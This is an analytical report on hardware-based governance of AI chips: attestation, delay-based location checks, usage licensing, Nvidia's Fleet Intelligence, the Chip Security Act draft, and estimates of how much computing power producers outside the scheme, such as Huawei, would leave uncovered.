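# On-chip governance of AI chips when some producers stay outside the scheme

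## What are on-chip governance mechanisms, and which chips carry them?

On-chip governance is the control of computing power through mechanisms in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device). These mechanisms report on the chip or limit its use. The chips concerned are AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations behind training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend series is a Chinese one. The term "hardware-enabled mechanism" is common in the literature, and the idea is older than its application to AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's iPhones and MacBooks that helps to deter theft by letting only legitimate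 firmware and operating systems run on the device.

Governments look to chips to govern AI because anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in minutes, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML and a few others build the machines for making them. The paper also cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule on them would affect few other chips. This is a good argument for the supply chain it describes, but it weakens as more accelerators come from other supply chains.

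The United States and its allies restrict where AI accelerators may go, to limit military and surveillance use by adversaries. But export controls apply when a chip is sold or shipped. After that, officials have no accurate and reliable way to learn where it is, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. Smugglers exploit this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which traced $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion, and the firm denies wrongdoing.

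On-chip mechanisms, such as a function that reports a chip's location or stops it from working without permission, would extend control past the sale. Only the maker can build in such a function, although someone else could attach a separate security device afterwards. This report therefore uses "the coalition" for the states and firms that agree to install or require on-chip mechanisms, and "outside producer" for a chip maker that the coalition's rules do not bind, most obviously Huawei.

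### Attestation

The other mechanisms depend on attestation, which is a chip's proof of its identity and state. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key inside the chip, where the owner cannot read it, and vouches for the matching public key with a certificate. Anyone with the public key can check signatures made with the secret key, and nobody can forge one without the secret key. To prove its state, the chip computes fingerprints of its firmware and settings, which change if someone alters them, and signs the fingerprints. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with known-good values.

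Nvidia already runs such a service. According to Nvidia, a program on the host computer collects the measurements from the GPU, whose on-device certificates trace back to the company. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates with each firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

Nvidia can do this because it put the key in the chip and knows what the correct firmware looks like. A U.S. regulator who wanted the same assurance about a Huawei processor would need Huawei to provide both the key and the firmware information.

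### Location verification

IAPS sorts the methods for locating a device into three families. A device can work out its own position, as a phone does with GPS, and report it, but anyone can fake GPS signals with equipment costing around $200, and satellite reception inside a data centre is poor. A device can also report which cell towers or wifi routers it detects, but this relies on insecure public infrastructure and would probably require adding an antenna to the chip. The third family estimates location from signal delay. It is the least precise, placing a chip within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but IAPS recommends it because it is the hardest to fool.

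A delay check goes like this:

1. A server at a known place, which the literature calls a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The elapsed time sets a maximum distance, because no signal can outrun light.

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the chip needs *p* of them to compute its signature, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

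*d* ≤ 200 × (*t* − *p*) / 2.

If *p* is ignored, a 10 ms round trip means at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Every further millisecond of delay, whatever its cause, adds 100 km to the radius. With several landmarks the verifier gets several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap.

How useful a reply-time check is depends on geography. Take a chip whose owner says it is in Singapore (the arithmetic here is illustrative). China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server over fibre in much less than 20 ms, and a 10 ms reply would show that the chip is not in China. Even if the owner cheated by building a radio link, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, a 10 ms reply would still put the chip within 1,500 km. Hanoi, however, is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there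 would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was outside China. This is why IAPS considers checking that a chip is outside a restricted country much closer to a solution than locating any chip anywhere.

The owner can always delay a reply, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be and so weakens the proof of its location. A cheating owner needs the chip to seem closer to the landmark than it is. Relaying the challenge through a computer near the landmark doesn't achieve this, because the message still has to travel to the real chip for a signature. Two other attacks work. The first is possible if the verifier assumes ordinary internet delays, with their congestion and indirect routing, to get a tighter estimate than physics guarantees. IAPS warns that an adversary could then use dark fibre, which is spare optical cable without those delays, to reply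 faster than expected. The second and more serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a laptop beside the landmark, which can then answer on time for a chip a continent away.

The maker has to supply a key that stays secret even from the chip's owner, and signed firmware so that the owner cannot replace the routine that answers the challenge. Someone must also maintain the landmarks. IAPS, a proponent of the scheme, thought that software alone would probably be enough on the chip side, and estimated that setting up the scheme and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

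A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent time on accelerators located lawfully in Malaysia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted that practice separately with a rule that, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*, requires a licence whenever a data centre, even one in a third country, supplies large-scale computing power for AI to firms from China or other restricted states.

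### Usage licensing

A chip that fails a location check keeps working. Under usage licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid digital licence, which expires unless renewed. CNAS (2024) describes a security module that ties the chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Under this proposal, they could withhold renewal from, for example, an owner who acquired the chip in breach of export controls or a user who refuses a legally required check.

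In outline, the chip stores the licensing authority's public key. The authority issues a licence, a short signed message that specifies one chip and how much use is permitted. The owner loads the message, and the chip's firmware checks the signature, records the licence as spent and starts counting use. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the firmware slows or stops the chip.

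None of this needs a live connection, since a licence could arrive on a memory stick. This is why the mechanism is called "offline licensing". A smuggler can avoid a remote shutdown command by keeping a chip off the internet, but the licence will still expire.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips that customers already own. It needs three hardware features, which Petrie calls relatively common. Firmware verification ensures that the chip runs only code the maker has signed, so the owner can't install firmware that omits the licence check. Rollback protection prevents a return to an older signed version that never had the check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents when the power is off, so the chip still has a record after a restart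 of which licences it has used up.

Petrie judged that existing chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year, and that makers might accept it because it could allow sales that export rules would otherwise forbid. This engineering estimate is based on a design. It assumes that makers will write and sign a firmware update, and that the update can be installed on chips whose owners have strong reasons to refuse it. The firmware check would also be a single point of failure against an attacker with physical access to the chip.

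*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that deactivate or limit themselves outside an authorised area and periodically confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them. These features are expected to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to provide perfect security, and export controls would stay in place.

### Who installs them now

The clearest working example is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025. It covers attestation and, more loosely, location. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends data on temperature, power, faults and utilisation to Nvidia's cloud. The service supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This excludes the H100, a Hopper chip that analysts use as a yardstick for computing power.

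Nvidia's technical account of the service does not explain how it determines a chip's location. Tom's Hardware reports that the software estimates location from the data the GPU sends and from network delay, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The service is read-only and has no feature that stops a chip from running, so it does not include usage licensing.

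Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional for most customers in its first year. Nvidia then reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian providers to enrol if they wanted official cloud partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool of non-US "neocloud" providers, specialist firms that rent out AI computing power. The announcement came in the week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about chips reaching China. It included no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed enforcement procedure or penalty. An executive at one affected partner, the Illinois company International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU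 Smuggling*, that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approved for GPUs.

Nvidia says more than 100,000 GPUs are enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, some of which may not support attestation. O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for training one frontier system in 2025. In late 2026, the tool was therefore monitoring about as many chips as a single leading developer had a year or two earlier.

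Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products when the Commerce Department audits them. Smugglers will not enrol, so the tool helps against smuggling when chips that should appear in it do not. For example, a provider that bought ten thousand GPUs but can show only six thousand would have to account for the rest. To spot such a gap, an auditor needs a reliable record of who bought what, and those records exist only where the seller cooperates.

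### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that Nvidia can change. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make a similar requirement law. The fullest public version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, offered in the House on 28 June. This section describes that draft, and the final text may differ.

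The draft covers chips and computers under the main US export-control entries for advanced AI hardware, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes central processing units and network switches. It applies when a product goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one, and it sets no requirement for chips in the United States. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require covered products to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

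The draft law defines a mechanism so broadly that a chip could comply with no on-chip mechanism. Location checks by timed signals to a trusted landmark server qualify, as do periodic on-site audits and periodic statements by a reliable company, such as one with US headquarters, that it can account for all its chips. The draft also does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.

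Under a rule of construction in the bill, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is narrower than the ban on kill switches that people often describe. The bill does not instruct the Secretary to impose usage licensing, but another clause preserves existing enforcement powers, and makers may still build in licensing voluntarily. It is fairly clear, though, that Congress is moving towards chips that reveal diversion and is in no hurry to require chips that shut down.

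The timetable allows 210 days for a report to Congress, 270 days for proposed regulations and a year for the final rule. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, binding requirements would arrive around the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms could follow after a further assessment, due within two years of enactment. The Secretary could also keep a record of each covered product's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information for it.

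One provision directly concerns producers outside the rules. The Secretary must assess every year how competitive foreign chips of the same class are, and may waive the Act's requirements if all three of these conditions hold: the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, they are inconsistent with national security, and existing export-control powers have failed to deal with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that the requirements do not cover. The drafters evidently expected such chips to exist and, if there were enough of them, were prepared to drop the mechanisms on American chips.

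The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in the spring of 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In July the bill was on course to be included in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, a supporter (*Tech*, 2026). By November the Senate text contained it, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers on the measure without endorsing it.

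The latest report is from early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put the Act into the final defence package, with minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released that package, and neither chamber had passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment looked likely but not certain.

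Eastland also recalls that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier dismissed chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's announcement that week makes it hard to maintain that tracking may be infeasible. The objection that it is untested still has some force, because Fleet Intelligence has yet to face a determined adversary in public.

### Four ways a chip escapes coverage

Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing power on chips with a working mechanism. At the end of 2026, the coalition is little more than one dominant chip designer and one government with a bill close to passage, which leaves many chips outside it for different reasons.

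Some chips predate the mechanism. Hopper chips have no attestation under Fleet Intelligence. Petrie's design shows that firmware updates might reach some older chips, but an owner who keeps a chip offline never has to install them. Chips without the mechanism go out of use slowly, as they wear out or become uneconomic to run.

In other cases the owner has disabled the mechanism. With Fleet Intelligence, the owner currently only has to remove a program from a server. To disable a well-built mechanism in firmware or hardware, the owner would have to extract a key or physically alter the chip, and perhaps repeat this for thousands of chips. IAPS points out that a missing or implausible report can prompt an investigation, but this works only if the regulator knows that the chip exists.

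Some chips fall outside the rules. The June draft of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States and chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Nvidia's November requirement covers neoclouds abroad but does not mention other foreign buyers. These exemptions matter because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Legislators or Nvidia could remove an exemption by rewording the rule.

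The remaining chips come from a producer outside the coalition. They never had a mechanism the coalition could use, and no coalition authority holds a certificate for their keys. Neither an Nvidia update nor a US regulation will add such a mechanism. Better engineering and waiting for old chips to retire do not help, and new production adds more of these chips. The rest of this report is about them.

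## How much AI computing power would the mechanisms miss?

If all American designers of AI accelerators built in a working mechanism, outside producers would still make about 3% of the world's new AI computing power. If only Nvidia did, the mechanisms would miss about a third. Both figures are estimates, because chip designers seldom publish exact sales and the counts for Huawei come from outside analysts.

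### Production by maker

Analysts put different chips on one scale by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

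*Ranked*, a chart from the data-visualisation site Voronoi, uses this measure for the last quarter of 2025. It gives Nvidia's percentage, and the others can be calculated by division.

| Maker | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

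The four American firms make 97% of this total, and all are subject to US law. But Nvidia's November requirement does not apply to chips from Google, AMD and Amazon, which together supply almost a third of the total. Until recently, Google was the only direct buyer of its TPUs, and sales to other firms, such as Anthropic, were due to begin in 2026.

The table leaves out some smaller makers. Microsoft and Meta design chips for their own use, though Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of those to the Siyuan 590, its data-centre accelerator, and rates each at 0.26 of an H100, or roughly 29,000 H100e for the year, compared with 530,000 for Huawei. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also make accelerators, but Epoch's sales data do not cover them.

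Nvidia's disclosures give some idea of how far off such estimates can be. Its chief executive said that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model, which works back from revenue and prices, gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. Huawei offers no such check. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend output ranging from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to 805,000, as projected by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch settles on about 800,000 and suggests that the low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. If the true number were half or double Epoch's figure, Huawei's share of the table would still be small, at about 1.5% or 6%.

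### Chip counts, computing power and market share

Huawei's output is much smaller relative to Nvidia's in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million GPUs, so Huawei will make about a quarter as many. In computing power, the estimates are 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia, and at no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. By these estimates, the average Nvidia chip made this year has the computing power of nearly four H100s, and the average Ascend about 0.6.

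H100e measures theoretical peak arithmetic speed, which probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips in practice. Epoch's estimates imply that an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, is equivalent to about 77% of an H100. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, put it at 60%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so its customers get closer to each chip's theoretical speed.

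Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, than by arithmetic capacity. Bandwidth matters most when a model is producing text, because the chip then repeatedly reads the model's parameters. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would equal 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 by bandwidth, compared with about 0.5% and 1% by arithmetic capacity. Huawei is not a large producer by world standards under any of these conversions.

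Huawei could outsell Nvidia in China and still make under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia does, because market share there covers purchases in only one country, and export controls keep most of Nvidia's chips out of it. 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」* reports that Huawei executives claim a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia's, and that Morgan Stanley forecasts Chinese firms will hold 86% of that market in 2030, up from less than half in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's chief executive has said its share in China fell to zero. Huawei also admits that home demand far exceeds its supply and that it can send only small test quantities abroad.

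Whether the mechanisms cover a chip depends on who made it, wherever it ends up. Data on chips owned in China don't show how many were made there, because they include foreign chips. Analysts estimate that in 2024 Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a weakened chip designed for Chinese buyers. That is more than twice the 450,000 Ascends that Epoch AI credits to Huawei that year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists 1.12 million chips as attributed to China, and that total includes foreign ones.

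Chips from Chinese companies can also contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies by getting around export controls, The Decoder reports. So some of the chips that the mechanisms miss were made partly in the coalition's own supply chain. As Huawei's stocks of these foreign parts run out, it must rely on Chinese suppliers.

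### What limits Huawei's output

Making the logic dies no longer seems to be the main obstacle. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them on a process about as fine as TSMC's was several years ago. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Its baseline scenario for Huawei's Ascend chips needs at most 20,000 a month. However, SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC, and JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with three for similar TSMC processes. Huawei must also share the wafers with Cambricon, which has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, and with phone processors, which use the same production lines according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI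 chips in 2026*.

The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Three firms outside China (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce HBM in volume.

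Epoch's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei is managing:

- 750,000 chips use ordinary, slower memory that China makes in quantity.
- 430,000 use the remaining foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Only about a sixth of the year's Ascends, then, rely on the Chinese HBM that Huawei will need once the foreign stock has gone.

Other forecasts for 2026 differ, partly because they count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites people who said Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies, including those already in its inventory. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to make 800,000 to 850,000 large dies, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. A 910C contains two dies, so those forecasts correspond to about 800,000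 and 400,000 such chips. At 0.77 H100e each, that is roughly 600,000 and 300,000 H100e, compared with Epoch's 880,000. The conversion is illustrative, since Huawei's newer chips use smaller dies. Published forecasts therefore differ by a factor of nearly three, but the highest is under 4% of Nvidia's output.

For later years, Epoch AI works out how many chips China's memory supply could support. It starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, assigns Huawei 75% of the result at first and 65% by 2028, and multiplies by the computing power Huawei's planned chips attach to each gigabyte. Epoch adds two more speculative scenarios:

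| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch calls the smuggling scenario implausible because it would take more than $40 billion of memory. The 2028 row with only Chinese HBM is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, since it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Epoch sees no sign of more such chips in Huawei's roadmap, but a shortage could change the roadmap.

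Better chips would also raise output, since each gigabyte of scarce memory would support more calculation. In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But Nvidia is improving faster. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9. SMIC's transistors will probably stay about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030.

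These forecasts suggest that outside producers might make about 1% of new computing power in 2028 if they have only Chinese HBM, and 10–15% in 2030 in the optimistic scenario. Both figures assume that Nvidia keeps making about 65% of the coalition's output and that other Chinese designers produce half as much as Huawei, roughly in line with the memory left for them in Epoch's forecast. The 2030 figure is deliberately high because it assumes the coalition's production stays at its 2028 level.

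### How quickly coverage could rise

Even a mechanism on every new coalition chip would start from nothing, because none of the older chips would have it. Call the world's stock of AI computing power 1 at the moment the mechanism starts to ship, and suppose the stock grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it is *g*ᵗ, of which *g*ᵗ − 1 is new. If outside producers make a share *s* of the new computing power, the coalition's chips make up (1 − *s*)(*g*ᵗ − 1). Dividing by the whole stock gives

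coverage = (1 − *s*)(1 − 1/*g*ᵗ).

The term 1/*g*ᵗ represents the remaining old stock and shrinks towards zero. The factor 1 − *s* stays constant, so coverage never exceeds it, however long the coalition waits.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for that rate. The table compares this growth with a slower rate of doubling each year. The calculations are illustrative and don't account for chips that owners retire.

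| Growth *g* | Outsiders' share *s* | After 2 years | After 4 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 72.8% | 90.9% | 97% |
| 2 | 10% | 67.5% | 84.4% | 90% |
| 2 | 30% | 52.5% | 65.6% | 70% |
| 3.3 | 3% | 88.1% | 96.2% | 97% |
| 3.3 | 10% | 81.7% | 89.2% | 90% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 63.6% | 69.4% | 70% |

At the recent growth rate, old chips soon have little effect on coverage. With *s* at 10%, coverage after four years is within a percentage point of its ceiling, and outside producers account for nearly all the computing power still missed. But growth may slow. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's yearly output will rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, a little over a doubling each year. If other makers kept the same pace, growth in the total stock would gradually fall towards that rate, so the rows for *g* = 2 may be a better guide to the late 2020s than the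 rows for *g* = 3.3.

The 30% rows are far above any forecast for Chinese producers this decade, but they are close to what would happen if Nvidia installed mechanisms and Google, AMD and Amazon did not. At late-2025 shares, the ceiling would then be 65.5%. So the choices of those three American companies now affect coverage about ten times as much as Huawei's production does.

Rapid growth also makes coverage respond quickly to changes in *s*. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of it at the end of that year is less than a year old. A jump in Chinese production would therefore reduce coverage almost at once, and the coalition's high coverage in earlier years would do little to offset the drop.

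Real coverage would be lower than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that every coalition chip has a working mechanism from the start. The June draft of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that the largest cloud companies, most of them American, own the majority of the world's AI computing power. Retirement would offset this slightly, because the oldest chips, which lack the mechanism, would leave service first.

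Even high coverage can leave a large amount of computing power outside the scheme. If Nvidia's 23 million H100e in 2026 are about 65% of the coalition's production, the world will add about 36 million H100e this year, and 3% of that is about a million. That is in theory enough for about ten clusters of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size that O'Gara and colleagues called typical for training a frontier system. DeepSeek may soon have a cluster close to that size. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. Each has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so the site would have around 80,000 H100e without coalition mechanisms. DeepSeek intends to use it for running models, which depends less on the connections between chips than training does.

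### Development time and the closing window

The formula counts time from when makers begin to ship the mechanism, and that date depends on the kind of mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Location checks in software are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no new research. Meters that count a chip's operations, and hardware switches that stop the chip, still need research and development.

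Ansari's timeline for on-chip mechanisms comes from a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They estimated that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and that sufficiently widespread deployment would take about 4 more years. The total is about five and a half to eight years, so work begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

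Ansari compares this timetable with the closing window for on-chip governance. Governments' leverage over chip design depends on the concentrated supply chain, and it weakens as production spreads and China's grows. Ansari argues that the window is also shrinking because developers are learning to train models across distant sites and better algorithms need less computing power for the same result. The window closes around 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one. A programme started in 2027 would at best finish just after the pessimistic date, and at worst about a year before the optimistic one. Ansari concludes that there is essentially no margin for delay.

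The conclusion depends heavily on dates that are judgements. Aarne, Fist and Withers were estimating how long an engineering project would take when no working prototype existed. Their figure of four years for deployment is also a judgement, but the coverage formula allows a rough check. If outside producers account for 3% of computing power, coverage would reach 91% after four years if total computing power doubles each year, or 88% after two years if it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. Deployment could therefore be quicker than they expected, provided that designers put the mechanism on every new chip.

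The years 2032 and 2036 have the weakest support. Ansari presents them as the edges of two scenarios but gives no calculation for them, and draws on sources that disagree about China. Shrivastava calls Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in key segments, while Cheung reports that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Epoch AI's production forecasts favour Shrivastava's view up to 2030. Epoch expects China to have no domestic supply of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, until after 2030, and even in its optimistic memory scenario Huawei produces less than a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2028. Its forecasts do not cover 2032 to 2036.

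Distributed training and better algorithms make uncovered chips more useful without lowering coverage, since neither changes who makes the chips. Better algorithms would let a developer do more with the same million H100e, and distributed training would let it spread the work over sites too small to attract attention. The window could therefore close, in Ansari's sense, while coverage was still above 90%.

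## Do mechanisms on coalition chips still constrain a country that makes its own?

Mechanisms on coalition chips still constrain a country that makes its own, but only to the extent that it relies on coalition chips. Producers outside the scheme account for about 3% of the world's new AI computing power, but a much larger share of China's.

### Four sources of computing power

A country outside the coalition can get computing power from chips its own firms make, coalition chips imported under licence, smuggled coalition chips, and coalition chips abroad that its firms rent over the internet. Suppose such a country has 100 units of computing power: 40 from its own chips, 35 from licensed imports, 15 from smuggling and 10 from renting. Suppose also that every coalition chip carries a working mechanism. These numbers are invented to show what each tool can reach.

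| Source | Units | Location verification | Usage licensing | Sales ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips | 40 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Licensed imports | 35 | Confirms they are in the country | Can stop them | Ends new deliveries |
| Smuggled chips | 15 | Exposes them | Can stop them | Already applies, and smugglers evade it |
| Chips rented abroad | 10 | Confirms they are abroad | Can stop them | No effect unless it also covers renting |

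Location verification exposes the 15 smuggled units, which gives the coalition a reason to investigate whoever sold them. The check is almost useless for the 35 imported units, because those chips are supposed to be in the country and an estimate accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres cannot distinguish a commercial data centre from a military one in the same city. It also doesn't flag the 10 rented units, which are where their owner declared them.

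Usage licensing could apply to up to 60 units, counting the imported, smuggled and rented chips together. If the licensing authority refused every renewal, the country would have 40 units left once the last licences expired. A job that had kept all 100 units busy for a month would then take two and a half. In practice the effect would be smaller, because some owners would defeat the mechanism and a government would probably cut off importers who had kept to their terms only in a serious confrontation.

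If the coalition had banned sales from the start, the country would have 65 units in normal times instead of 100. If the mechanism never fails, the country would have 40 units in a crisis with or without the ban, because the coalition could withdraw the licences of imported chips as well as smuggled and rented ones. If owners had found a way round the mechanism, the country would keep all 100 units without the ban and 65 with it. So if the country's own output is taken as fixed, selling it chips with a licence function never leaves it with less computing power than refusing to sell. The case for selling has to rest on something else, such as revenue or the hope that foreign supply will slow the growth of the country's own industry.

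### Licensed imports

China's actual mix of chips is only partly known. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at about 880,000 H100 equivalents, and Cambricon and other Chinese designers add to that.

The licensed route widened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. Until then, the Commerce Department had presumed that it would refuse such sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January 2026 it began to review applications case by case, subject to security requirements, according to *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), published by its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

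The policy sets a ceiling of 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), Commerce's measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is twice the rate of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary, gives approximate values of 15,832 for the H100 and H200, 20,919 for the MI325X and 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200. The MI325X is therefore just under the ceiling, and the B200 is well above it.

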